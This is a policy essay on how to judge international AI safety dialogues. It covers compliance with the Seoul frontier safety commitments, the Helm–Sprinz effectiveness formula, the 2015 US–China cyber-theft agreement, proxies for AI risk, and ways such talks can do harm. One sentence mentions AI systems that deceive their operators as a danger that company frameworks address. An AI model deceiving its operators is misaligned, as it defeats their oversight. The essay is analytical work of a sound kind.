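| Publish a safety framework on severe risks by the summit in France | Look for the document and its date | What counts as a framework |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Read the framework | Where the thresholds lie |
| Not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above them | Hardly at all, unless the company discloses its own tests | Whether a model has crossed a threshold |
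| Explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks | Read the explanation | Whether outsiders take part at all |

On the scale of Abbott and colleagues, obligation is low because the companies describe the commitments as voluntary. Delegation is close to zero because no outside body has the authority to rule that a company has broken a commitment, although companies should define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". Precision is uneven: the deadline is exact, and the signatories accept that others should be able to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but the most important clause, on not deploying dangerous models, depends on thresholds that each company sets for itself.

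Companies could also publish a framework as promised but weaken it with escape clauses, which a count of published frameworks would miss. In the framework it published just before the summit in France, Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Meta limited some of its security measures to what was "commercially practicable".

Even counting who kept the promise is difficult, partly because the list of signatories grew. Officials added names to the UK government's official page for the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks what each company has published in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. As of March 2025, it listed frameworks from ten of the original sixteen signatories,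 though xAI's was a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The remaining four, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, had published nothing of the kind.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen companies more harshly in a tracker, announcing the results nine days after the deadline. Ten of the sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B−. The group found risk thresholds vague and incomplete throughout, including at OpenAI and Microsoft, but credited several companies with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons and AI systems that deceive their operators.

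The two sources mostly agree about the facts, but METR recorded whether a document existed, while The Midas Project judged whether it did what the company had promised. On the G7 Research Group's scale, METR's list scores 66% if xAI's draft and the texts from IBM and Samsung count as partial compliance. The Midas Project's results score 50% if the six companies with an F are given −1 and the four others that fell short are given 0, or 38% if everything short of full compliance counts as failure. An evaluator could therefore cite 66% to call Seoul a success or 38% to call it a failure.

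More companies published their policies later, but slowly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* put the number of companies with published policies at twelve in August 2025, only one more than in March. By August, four more companies had joined the original sixteen.

The best evidence for 2026 is a set of grades for quality. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks reviewers to grade leading developers on six subjects, including their safety frameworks. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gave the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, those of Meta and xAI a D+, and that of Zhipu, now called Z.ai, a D−. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July, again ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind highest. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*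 (2026) reports that no company's overall grade was higher than Anthropic's C+. Two Seoul signatories, xAI and Mistral, failed, and the reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

These grades cover much more than the Seoul text, so a low one doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Weakening a framework may not be a breach either, because the signatories reserved the right to change their approaches as long as they said so publicly and gave reasons. To call a revision a breach, an evaluator has to show that the company hid it, failed to explain it, or abandoned something the Seoul text requires.

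### What a closer audit found

The most careful scoring of AI companies' promises covers commitments made to a single national government. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies, including nine of the original Seoul signatories, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues broke these commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a paper for a 2025 conference on AI ethics. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The whole team settled any disagreements.

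OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was a little over 50%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Companies also scored poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because of their 2024 agreements with the US testing centre.

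A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which is different from finding a breach. A company may have good reasons not to publish how it guards its weights, and several companies that scored zero on weight security develop few models of their own. High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because those that made no such systems passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

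The two scorers initially agreed on about 76% of their judgements, and the vague wording of the commitments was one of the main reasons they disagreed on the rest. For example, the researchers gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. If two fair-minded people reading the same documents disagree on about a quarter of the cases, a difference of a few points between companies isn't meaningful. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion, and that companies report on what they have done, for example after six months. The Seoul text came closer to this than the White House text because it required a public document by a known date.

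### High compliance and shallow promises

All sixteen companies met the indicator for reporting what their models can do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since companies want customers to know what their products are good for. Companies therefore need no extra effort to keep a promise to report capabilities.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that governments comply with most treaties largely because most treaties require little, so compliance alone is weak evidence of cooperation. An agreement's depth matters more, meaning how far it requires participants to depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a participant can gain by cheating, and the stronger the penalty has to be to prevent it.

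Suppose, for illustration, that breaking a public safety promise costs an AI company $20 million in lost contracts. The company will publish a framework that takes $1 million of staff time to write, so a summit that asked only for the framework would have an excellent compliance record. But the company will not delay a new model by three months if the delay costs $500 million, unless it has some other reason to do so. Penalties alone would make it keep that promise only if they were more than 25 times as large.

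The G7 scores fit this account fairly well. In *G7 France*, Dobson attributes the high compliance with G7 promises on development to low-cost actions that leaders directly control. At Kananaskis, members scored +0.63 for reiterating their commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East. The lowest score, −0.38, went to a promise to produce a roadmap with criteria for trade in critical minerals, which required members to agree on a document. At Seoul, the part of the promise that outsiders can check most easily, publishing a framework, was also shallow for signatories such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both published one in 2023. It was deeper for companies such as Naver and G42, which had not, although they might have written one anyway as their competitors did.

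Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes had set out the opposing view three years earlier, in *On Compliance* (1993). They thought that governments generally intend to keep the agreements they sign, partly because they negotiate terms that suit them and partly because they feel obliged to comply. When governments fall short, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, a lack of money, expertise or administrative capacity, and the time it takes to change how a country works. Penalties do little to fix these problems, while clearer rules, open reporting, technical help and ways of settling disputes do more. Abbott and colleagues describe this as a dispute between a "managerial" school and one that puts enforcement first.

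For AI companies, Chayes and Chayes are probably right about ambiguity. IBM could argue in good faith that a summary of its existing practices was enough, and the disagreements between scorers in Wang and colleagues' study show how easily such disputes arise. Some evidence supports their point about capacity too. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that publishes technical guidance on meeting commitments like these, averaged 74% in that study, against 41% for the other ten companies. The guidance may have helped, but the members include the largest and richest developers, which already had more to publish. The researchers also suspect that early signatories scored better because the commitments already suited the way they did business.

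Lack of capacity is a poor excuse for failing to publish a framework, since a company that can train a large language model can pay a few people to write down when it would stop. It explains the retreat from pause commitments even less well, because that retreat involved some of the best-resourced developers in the world. If breaches came mainly from confusion or lack of means, they should be most common among small companies and vague promises. Instead, leading companies retreated from the promise that would most disadvantage them against their rivals, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have predicted.

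The two accounts have different remedies, so it matters which one fits a particular failure. If Samsung misunderstood what a framework should cover, a phone call from the organisers might fix it. If a company understands the promise but expects to lose billions by keeping it, more guidance will not help, and the dialogue needs someone with the power to penalise the company. An evaluator can start to tell the two apart by checking whether the signatory improved after receiving clarification or help.

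Shallow promises have some value, as the ozone agreements show, but a compliance score should come with an estimate of the promise's depth, which is easiest to make before scoring starts. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that G7 leaders, at their summit in Évian in June 2026, agreed to the "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. This promise is closer to safety than anything in the two latest compliance reports. A scorer could list what each member already shared when it made the promise, and give full marks only to those that later shared more.

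## Judging by risk reduced against what would have happened anyway

Suppose that by 2027 every G7 member shares more data on AI models than it did before the Évian summit. The world might still be no safer, because the data might be about minor dangers or nobody might act on it. Members might also have shared just as much without the summit.

For people who judge dialogues by risk reduced, these doubts matter more than the compliance record. Governments hold AI safety summits to reduce harm, and a kept promise or an open phone line is useful only if it helps do that. The best argument for this view is that attention is scarce. Ministers can attend only a few summits a year, and a safety researcher who spends a month preparing for one isn't testing models that month. If organisers take credit for changes that were coming anyway, governments will keep paying for meetings that do little to reduce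 risk.

By this standard, a dialogue with a poor compliance record can also count as a success. Suppose a company promises to delay every dangerous model by three months but delays each by only one month. It has broken its promise, but it may still have reduced risk more than a competitor that promised to publish a framework and did so.

An evaluator who takes this view has to compare the danger now with the danger there would have been without the dialogue. The danger before the dialogue is a poor estimate of the latter, since technology, laws and public opinion would have changed anyway.

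### A score for international agreements

Researchers who study environmental treaties have worked on this problem for decades. They call a set of international rules and the institutions around it a "regime". In 1992, Arild Underdal, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, distinguished whether a regime matters from whether it has solved the problem it addresses. An evaluator answers the first question by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the regime, and the second by comparing what happened with the best result that was possible.

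Helm and Sprinz, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, combined the two comparisons in one score:

effectiveness = (actual performance − no-regime baseline) ÷ (best collective result − no-regime baseline)

All three quantities use the same unit, such as the percentage by which countries cut their emissions:

- Actual performance is what countries did, including those that never signed.
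- The no-regime baseline is what they would have done if the regime had not existed. For a dialogue, this is the no-dialogue baseline.
- The best collective result is what they would have done under a perfect regime, with each country taking full account of the harm it causes to others.

The denominator is the largest possible improvement, and the score is the share of it that the regime achieved. A score of 0 means the regime made no difference, and a score of 1 means it did everything a perfect regime could have done.

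Here is an invented example. After a series of summits, independent experts test 55% of frontier models (the most capable ones) before release. Without the summits they would have tested 40%, and the best attainable share is 90%. The score is

(55 − 40) ÷ (90 − 40) = 15 ÷ 50 = 0.30

so the summits achieved 30% of what was possible. Now suppose that the baseline was really 50%, perhaps because insurers had begun to insist on tests. The score falls to

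(55 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50) = 5 ÷ 40 = 0.125

The higher baseline cuts the summits' apparent gain from 15 percentage points to 5, even though the models and the tests have not changed.

| Share tested without the summits | Gain from the summits (points) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25 | 0.42 |
| 40% | 15 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.125 |
| 55% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | −5 | −0.17 |

In the last row, the summits did harm. That could happen if, for example, governments dropped plans for a testing law because companies had promised to test voluntarily.

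Helm and Sprinz applied their measure to acid rain. Under a protocol signed in Helsinki in 1985, European governments promised to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30% between 1980 and 1993. Emissions fell by 49% across the 25 countries in the study, but Helm and Sprinz estimated that they would have fallen by 41% without any regime, so the regime added only 8 percentage points. The best collective result was a cut of 62%, which gives a score of 0.39 (the rounded figures here give 0.38). The promised cut was smaller than the estimated cut without a regime, so the protocol had little depth for Europe as a whole.

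This is also why they did not use the treaty's own target as the best result. If they had, any regime could have earned a high score by setting a low target.

### When nobody can observe the baseline

To estimate the baseline for sulphur, research teams in ten countries interviewed senior policy experts from government, environmental groups and universities. Helm and Sprinz asked a specialist on the regime as a whole the same questions, and averaged any answers that differed. For nitrogen oxides, the other pollutant in the study, they had only the specialist's estimates, and they advise more caution about the resulting score of 0.31.

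They used game theory to work out both the baseline and the best result. In their model, a country acting alone cuts emissions until a further cut would cost it more than the damage it prevents at home, ignoring damage abroad. The best result is what countries would choose if they counted damage everywhere. An AI company that decides alone how long to test a model has a similar reason to stop early, since other people bear much of the harm if the model is dangerous.

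The best result depends on assumptions too. Helm and Sprinz assumed that each extra unit of sulphur does more damage than the last. If every unit does the same damage, the best result becomes a cut of 76% and the score falls from 0.39 to 0.24. Where there was little room for improvement, small changes in performance can also change the score a lot. For nitrogen oxides in Bulgaria, a change of one percentage point in actual performance would move the score by 1.94, almost twice the length of the scale.

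Oran Young, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, pointed out that countries cooperate to some extent even without a regime, so a baseline of pure self-interest exaggerates what the regime achieved. He also thought the formula left out forces such as economic growth and new technology, that people would never agree on the best collective result, and that a focus on measurable behaviour missed what participants learn.

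Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal replied in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* that the point about self-interest was too general, because players in game theory can care about more than material gain. They largely accepted that the model leaves out important forces, but said the same is true of virtually all theories in political science. The dispute was more about method than about whether regimes work. Young later joined Underdal and Breitmeier to compare two large research projects, and they concluded in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* that regimes clearly make a difference.

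For AI, Young's doubt about the best result is probably the hardest to answer. Some participants would say the best result is for outsiders to test 90% of frontier models, while others would say that companies should not build such models yet. An evaluator can avoid some of this dispute by reporting the gain over the baseline (15 points in the invented example) next to the score, because the gain doesn't depend on how anyone defines the best result.

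The score still depends on the baseline, which nobody can observe. Two honest evaluators could have the same data on testing, yet one could give the invented summits 0.30 and the other 0.125, and no further data on testing would show who was right. They would have to argue about whether insurers, customers or new laws would have led to the same tests without the summits. A single score is therefore of very little use without its baseline.

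### The 2015 agreement on commercial cyber theft

An agreement between the United States and China shows that this comparison is hard even when someone has counted the harm. In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) also lists a hotline and a twice-yearly high-level dialogue on cybercrime. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments.

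Nine months later the American security company FireEye published *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study of 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or supported Chinese state interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016, the groups broke into networks 262 times, hitting American organisations in 182 cases and organisations in 25 other countries in the other 80. FireEye's monthly chart shows the change over time. Segal and Laskai, in *A New Old Threat*, read it as a fall from 60 compromised networks in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90% in two years.

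The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. A further drop followed in the months before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought the Chinese side might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups still broke into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan.

FireEye attributed the decline to several causes. Xi was centralising control of the army's hackers and cracking down on officers who used state resources for their own ends. Security companies had publicly exposed Chinese operations, and the United States had indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014 and threatened sanctions in 2015. FireEye described the agreement as only "one point amongst dramatic changes" that had been going on for years. The company sells protection against hackers, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the decline.

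The Helm–Sprinz formula shows how much depends on the baseline. For simplicity, take 10 compromised networks a month as the actual result and zero as the best one:

| What would have happened without the agreement | Compromised networks per month | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking stays at its level of February 2013 | 60 | 0.83 |
| Hacking declines, but less far (invented figure) | 20 | 0.50 |
| Hacking declines exactly as it did | 10 | 0 |

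The first baseline is hard to defend, because the decline was well under way before the two presidents met. Choosing between the other two is harder. American officials had been preparing sanctions in the summer of 2015, and according to Segal and Laskai, Beijing sent a senior official to negotiate in response. Without talks, the United States might have imposed the sanctions, which could have reduced hacking further or led China to retaliate. In a case like this, governments would usually have done something else if they hadn't talked, and the no-dialogue baseline is whatever they would have done.

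The start date matters too. Obama had raised the issue with Xi at a summit in June 2013, a year before the decline began. An evaluator of the signed text should ignore any drop before September 2015, unless hackers stopped because they expected an agreement, but someone evaluating the whole series of talks might count part of that drop as a result of the talks.

Even the count of break-ins is an imperfect measure of the harm. FireEye included every successful break-in, whatever its purpose. Some of the cases after September 2015 may have been spying that the agreement allowed, so zero is too strict as a best result. But fewer detected break-ins do not necessarily mean less theft. *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016) quotes American intelligence officials as saying that much of the hacking had moved from the army to the intelligence agencies, and FireEye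 found that the remaining attacks were more sophisticated. Security companies also told Reuters that Chinese hackers were spying more on political and military targets elsewhere, including in Russia, Japan and South Korea.

American accusations came later. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative reported that China "continues its policy and practice" of hacking American companies for their secrets. CyberScoop's *Trump administration says China broke Obama-Xi hacking agreement* noted that the report gave no specifics about incidents after 2015. The administration also announced tariffs on China around that time, so it had a motive to stress Chinese misconduct. A month later CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, saw fairly little evidence of intrusions that blatantly broke the agreement. In November Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said that China was well beyond the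 bounds of the agreement, but according to Reuters he also said that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015.

Joyce's two statements are compatible, because China could have broken its promise in 2018 and still have stolen less in 2016 than it would have without the agreement. The accusations are therefore stronger evidence about whether China complied than about whether the agreement reduced risk, though they suggest any benefit was short-lived.

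Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of hacking. China may never have meant to stop and may have moved the work to spies who were harder to catch. In that case, the agreement prevented little theft. Or China may have held back while relations were good and resumed once the United States imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment, in which case the agreement may have worked for two or three years. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, but it does rule out the claim that signing the agreement was enough to cut hacking by 90%.

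The agreement may also have had effects that FireEye could not measure by counting break-ins. China made similar pledges to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and the G20 adopted the same principle. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) thinks the bilateral deal made this wider adoption much easier. But Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, calls the pledge "short-lived and unenforceable" because neither government trusted the other to judge "intent". He expects similar trouble in talks about AI.

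### What could stand in for AI risk

FireEye could at least count break-ins. For AI catastrophes, evaluators need a proxy, something measurable that rises or falls with the risk. Helm and Sprinz faced a milder version of this problem and measured emissions rather than fish deaths, because emissions respond to policy quickly, good data exist, and scientists understand how sulphur harms lakes. No proxy for AI risk has all of these advantages.

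Testing coverage, the share of frontier models that outsiders test before release, is probably the easiest to measure. But a company can raise it by releasing ten harmless variants of a model and having them all tested, while the one model that carries most of the danger goes untested. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) points out that small changes in a prompt's wording can alter test results, and that nobody can anticipate every way a system might cause harm. It also cites Righetti's argument that tests are better at ruling out a dangerous ability than at confirming one. A model that can't answer questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that can answer them may or may not be able to help. An evaluator should therefore record what the tests covered and whether a bad result delayed a release.

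Incident reports are harder to interpret, because a rise can be good or bad news. Suppose companies report 20 serious incidents in one year and 60 in the next. If the true numbers were 200 and 120, incidents fell by 40% while reports tripled, because companies went from reporting a tenth of them to reporting half. If companies reported every incident in both years, incidents tripled. Evaluators could tell these cases apart by checking what share of the incidents that journalists or victims uncovered had already appeared in a company's reports.

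Security levels describe how well companies protect their models from theft. If nine companies guard a dangerous model well and a tenth guards an equally capable one poorly, a thief will go to the tenth, so the weakest company is a better guide to the risk than the average. A fixed level of security also gives less protection each year, since attackers improve. Outsiders can rarely check any of this, as Wang and colleagues found when they scored what companies had published about protecting model weights.

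A dialogue might also get companies to give testers more time, say 20 days before a release instead of 10. This probably helps, but the newer model may be able to do so many more things that 20 days of testing covers a smaller share of what could go wrong than 10 days did before. Companies might give testers more days but less access, for example by withholding the version without safeguards. If the release date is already fixed, a tester who finds a serious fault on the last day may not be able to change anything.

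Some treaty proposals use the computing power used to train a model as a rough sign of its danger. Companies find it hard to hide large amounts of computing power, and more of it tends to produce more capable models. But the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their lowest thresholds for regulation from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Better algorithms also let developers build equally capable models with less computing power, so a dialogue could keep training runs below a fixed limit while the danger grew.

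Each of these measures becomes less reliable once participants know that evaluators will use it to judge them. Evaluators can reduce this problem by using several measures that a company would find hard to improve at the same time without becoming safer. For instance, higher testing coverage probably reflects a real improvement in safety if outsiders also find more faults and companies delay more releases as a result.

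### Rare catastrophes

Critics of this standard say it can't work for the dangers that matter most. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and that a dialogue cuts it to 0.5%. This would be an enormous success. But the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise only from about 90% to about 95%, so ten such years would be very weak evidence that the dialogue had worked. A run without a catastrophe would have to last almost 140 years to be twice as likely with the dialogue as without it.

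The critics are right that nobody will be able to tell from a record of catastrophes whether a dialogue succeeded. Proxies such as the amount of testing only partly solve the problem, because whether more testing makes catastrophe less likely is itself a judgement. Applying the standard strictly might also lead funders to neglect crisis channels in favour of work that is easy to count.

But an evaluator can learn something without a precise baseline. In the invented testing example, the score is positive for every baseline below 55%, so the evaluator can ask whether outsiders would have tested 55% of models without the summits. That is much easier to argue about than whether the true score is 0.30 or 0.125. If everyone estimates the baseline at between 40% and 50%, they can agree that the summits helped and that most of the work remains. If the estimates run from 30% to 60%, the scores run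 from 0.42 to −0.17, and nobody knows whether the summits did any good.

Comparing rival baselines is useful for similar reasons. In the cyber case, it didn't produce a single credible score, but it eliminated the most flattering baseline and showed what further evidence would help, such as Chinese records of when and why the army's hackers received new orders. An evaluator can look for such evidence through process tracing, which means tracing the steps from a meeting to a decision.

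Organisers could make the baseline less speculative by collecting forecasts before a summit. They could ask officials, company staff and known sceptics how many models outsiders will test over the following year if the summit goes ahead, and how many if the hosts cancel it. Only the first forecast can be checked against events, but a forecaster who does well on it has earned some trust on the second. The forecasters would also have given their answers before knowing which ones would flatter the hosts. If most of them expected the same amount of testing either way, the hosts would have reason to change the agenda before the summit.

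## The case that dialogues achieve little or do harm

Sceptics think some dialogues do harm rather than just waste time, but they disagree about why. Security sceptics worry about what a rival gains from the talks. Safety critics worry that announcements take the place of rules. Others think that talks about extreme risks draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, or delay useful technology. Changing a dialogue to satisfy one group can strengthen another group's objection.

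### Security sceptics

Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, set out the security case in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. He argues that China is about eight months behind the United States in AI and believes it can catch up. Its government therefore worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists using AI, and sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it lacks. He thinks Beijing is unlikely to sign a substantive agreement because it would slow China down. If Beijing did sign one, nobody could verify its compliance, and McGuire expects it would not comply.

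He also argues from nuclear history. American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both governments, and within nine months they had agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban. Chinese leaders have had no such fright over AI. The US and China did agree in 2024 that humans would control nuclear weapons, but McGuire doubts that either would give up the advantages of AI anywhere else in its armed forces. The agreement on military decisions that the US Treasury secretary reported from Shenzhen does not necessarily refute him, because keeping a human involved need not mean using less AI.

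Others in Washington share the suspicion. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that a US–China channel would probably involve theft of intellectual property. IAPS notes that some US policymakers complain of having to make concessions just to get China to talk. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* (2026), held during the September summit, the China specialist Rush Doshi said that Xi wanted to lock in stable relations and use the time to gain leverage over the United States. If Doshi is right, a friendly summit serves Beijing's interests even if it produces almost nothing.

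The claim about concessions is the easiest to test. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to AI technology, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Two of the officials who sat beside Trump at the meeting ran departments that had helped draft the new limits. The talks clearly had not stopped Washington from tightening its limits, but the limits might have been tougher without them. To show that the talks softened the limits, an evaluator would need to find a measure that officials dropped or delayed, and evidence that they did so to protect the talks.

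McGuire still supports talks confined to safety, alongside tighter export controls. After the September summit, VOA reported his view that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship allows, but that talking could still help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. An evaluator who agrees with him should expect few written agreements and be strict about leaks and concessions.

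### Safety critics

Safety critics complain of almost the opposite, that leaders ask too little of each other. In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Prescott (2026) warned that the September summit might be remembered as a "fatal blunder" in which both governments and the AI industry preferred ceremony to action.

Dialogues could do harm by easing political pressure for binding rules. If an incident frightens voters into demanding such rules, leaders might meet and announce something, and the pressure might ease before any company has changed what it does. Companies can also point to a commitment they have signed when a legislator asks why they should not face a law.

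Trump's return from Asia in November is a possible example, because he could claim credit for AI guardrails that did not yet exist. He announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), neither government had explained what the guardrails would look like, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply them. Trump was under pressure at the time over a series of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House cyber director.

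Trump had long insisted that regulation would hold back American innovation, so on a more hopeful reading, even a vague promise of guardrails may make it harder for him to oppose rules later. If this reading is right, the governments will assign staff and publish a draft, whereas if the critics are right, no text will appear and officials will cite the guardrails as a reason to postpone domestic rules.

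An evaluator can look for delay in legislative records, for instance by checking whether ministers or lobbyists mentioned a summit when they argued against a bill. But an announcement can only displace a rule that was otherwise likely, so an empty declaration probably did little harm if parliament was going to reject the AI law anyway. The critics' case is strongest where a bill had enough votes and its sponsors withdrew it after a summit.

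### Critics with other priorities

People who work on fraud, surveillance or unfair hiring software can reasonably object that ministers spend their few days on AI discussing catastrophes that have not happened. Guest and colleagues recommend dialogues that cover only catastrophic risks from AI systems that behave in ways their developers did not intend. They accept that other risks matter and could have their own meetings, but they think participants who tried to cover every harm would treat each one superficially.

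This answer works only if the other meetings take place and have money and staff. At the G7, at least, the share of AI commitments dealing with risks of any kind has fallen sharply since 2018, so there is little sign that danger has crowded out everything else. An evaluator could check, without relying on speeches, whether government teams working on present harms lost people or funding to teams preparing for summits.

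The worry that dialogues could delay useful technology also has some merit. Guest and colleagues suggest discussing a proposal that AI researchers not always publish everything right away, and they acknowledge that this could slow beneficial discoveries. If a dialogue leads a company to hold back a medical model for two months, patients lose two months of its benefits, even if the delay was sensible. An evaluator should record the length of the delay, what the model was for, and whether testers found a fault in the meantime.

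### How a meeting can do damage

Guest et al. and IAPS both see promise in AI dialogues, so they have little reason to exaggerate the dangers. Of these dangers, governments worry most about the spread of know-how. Safety research overlaps a good deal with research on making AI more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people prefer. This makes the model easier to control but also more useful, including to an army. IAPS adds that safety research into the inner workings of models seems to have helped developers build models that handle longer texts.

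If a rival learns such a technique at a dialogue, the race may tighten and both sides may cut corners. More developers would also be able to build dangerous systems, and one of them might be careless. Still, Guest and colleagues warn against overstating the danger. Researchers who want to share an idea can already publish it, and those who think sharing is wrong will presumably keep quiet at a dialogue too. The exception is an idea that someone will discuss before publishing it. If the paper comes out three months after the dialogue, the rival learned the idea three months early, and an evaluator should count those three months as the harm.

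Participants can also reveal how capable their country's systems are without explaining how to build them. IAPS calls this unintended capabilities disclosure. Some participants may do it deliberately to build trust, and others may do it accidentally while discussing which research their companies fund. A rival that learns that the AI running a power grid is fragile knows what to attack, and a rival that becomes more certain of its opponent's capabilities may act more boldly.

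Disclosure may also speed up the race to build powerful AI, but this is less clear. IAPS compares two mathematical models of such races. In the older one, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, more information about competitors makes the race more dangerous. In the later one, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, this happens only if a small lead greatly improves a competitor's chance of winning. IAPS therefore considers national security a firmer reason for concern.

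*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former US officials see disclosure as an advantage because talks give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official could make the same argument about American vulnerabilities. Someone judging whether the talks make the world safer has to count both one side's intelligence gain and the other side's loss.

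Dialogues can also damage trust at home. Colleagues may see participants as disloyal for meeting a rival, as happened to some people associated with Pugwash, and officials may resent outsiders who seem to be conducting foreign policy. The people most concerned about safety would then lose influence over AI development. Warning that AI could cause a catastrophe can backfire too, because it implies that AI could be very powerful. Guest and colleagues say that they and people they know have repeatedly seen listeners react by wanting their own group to build AI faster, though they admit that this evidence is anecdotal.

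Finally, a group may take a position before it understands the question. If scientists from both countries endorse a fixed limit on computing power and better algorithms make it useless within a year, the scientists lose credibility, and governments may be stuck with a bad rule. Abstract wording makes this mistake more likely. Guest and colleagues cite a survey of 51 experts in which 98% supported each of the five most popular safety practices for AI companies. The people who ran the survey thought their abstract descriptions of the practices might have made the experts seem more united than they were.

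Guest and colleagues or IAPS propose or suggest most of the safeguards in this table:

| Harm | What an evaluator could observe | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how spreads | A method from the meeting appears in the other side's work before its inventors publish it | Ban technical specifics and choose participants who will respect the ban |
| Capabilities become known | In confidential interviews afterwards, participants describe facts that the other government meant to keep secret | Avoid asking what each country or company is investing in |
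| Participants lose standing | Officials stop taking their calls, or legislators attack them for attending | Invite people from third countries and with varied political views |
| Participants want to build faster | Private surveys before and after the meeting show a change | Keep military uses off the agenda |
| The group takes a premature position | Participants, asked separately, explain the same sentence differently | Publish disagreements and set a date to revise the text |

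Evaluators will miss many leaks, because a government that gains a secret has a strong incentive to hide it. They may also blame a dialogue for leaking an idea that the other side developed independently.

### Narrow agendas and the cost of silence

Careful choice of topics can prevent much of this. IAPS thinks experts can safely compare their experience of outside audits, regulation and methods of detecting abnormal behaviour in AI systems. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) wants the two governments to discuss how to test models for extreme dangers, without sharing specialist biological knowledge that could increase the risk or explaining how they get models to reveal sensitive data. Singer also opposes trading chips for safety promises.

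Singer disputes part of McGuire's picture of China. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled his company's. This is fairly good evidence that some Chinese experts take the dangers seriously, but much weaker evidence about whether their government would accept limits.

In *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander would drop arms control altogether and have technical experts exchange methods of testing models and reducing risks, without binding commitments. McGuire's worry about verification then largely disappears, because there are no commitments to verify. But safety critics will probably see that lack of commitments as exactly what they object to, since talks that require nothing of either government are unlikely to change what companies do.

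ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* suggests beginning with a working group on one or two manageable subjects. This could answer both objections if the group later takes on harder subjects. Evaluators should ask at the start what the easy subjects are supposed to lead to, and by when. Without an answer, they will have trouble telling whether the group is a cautious start or a permanent substitute for action.

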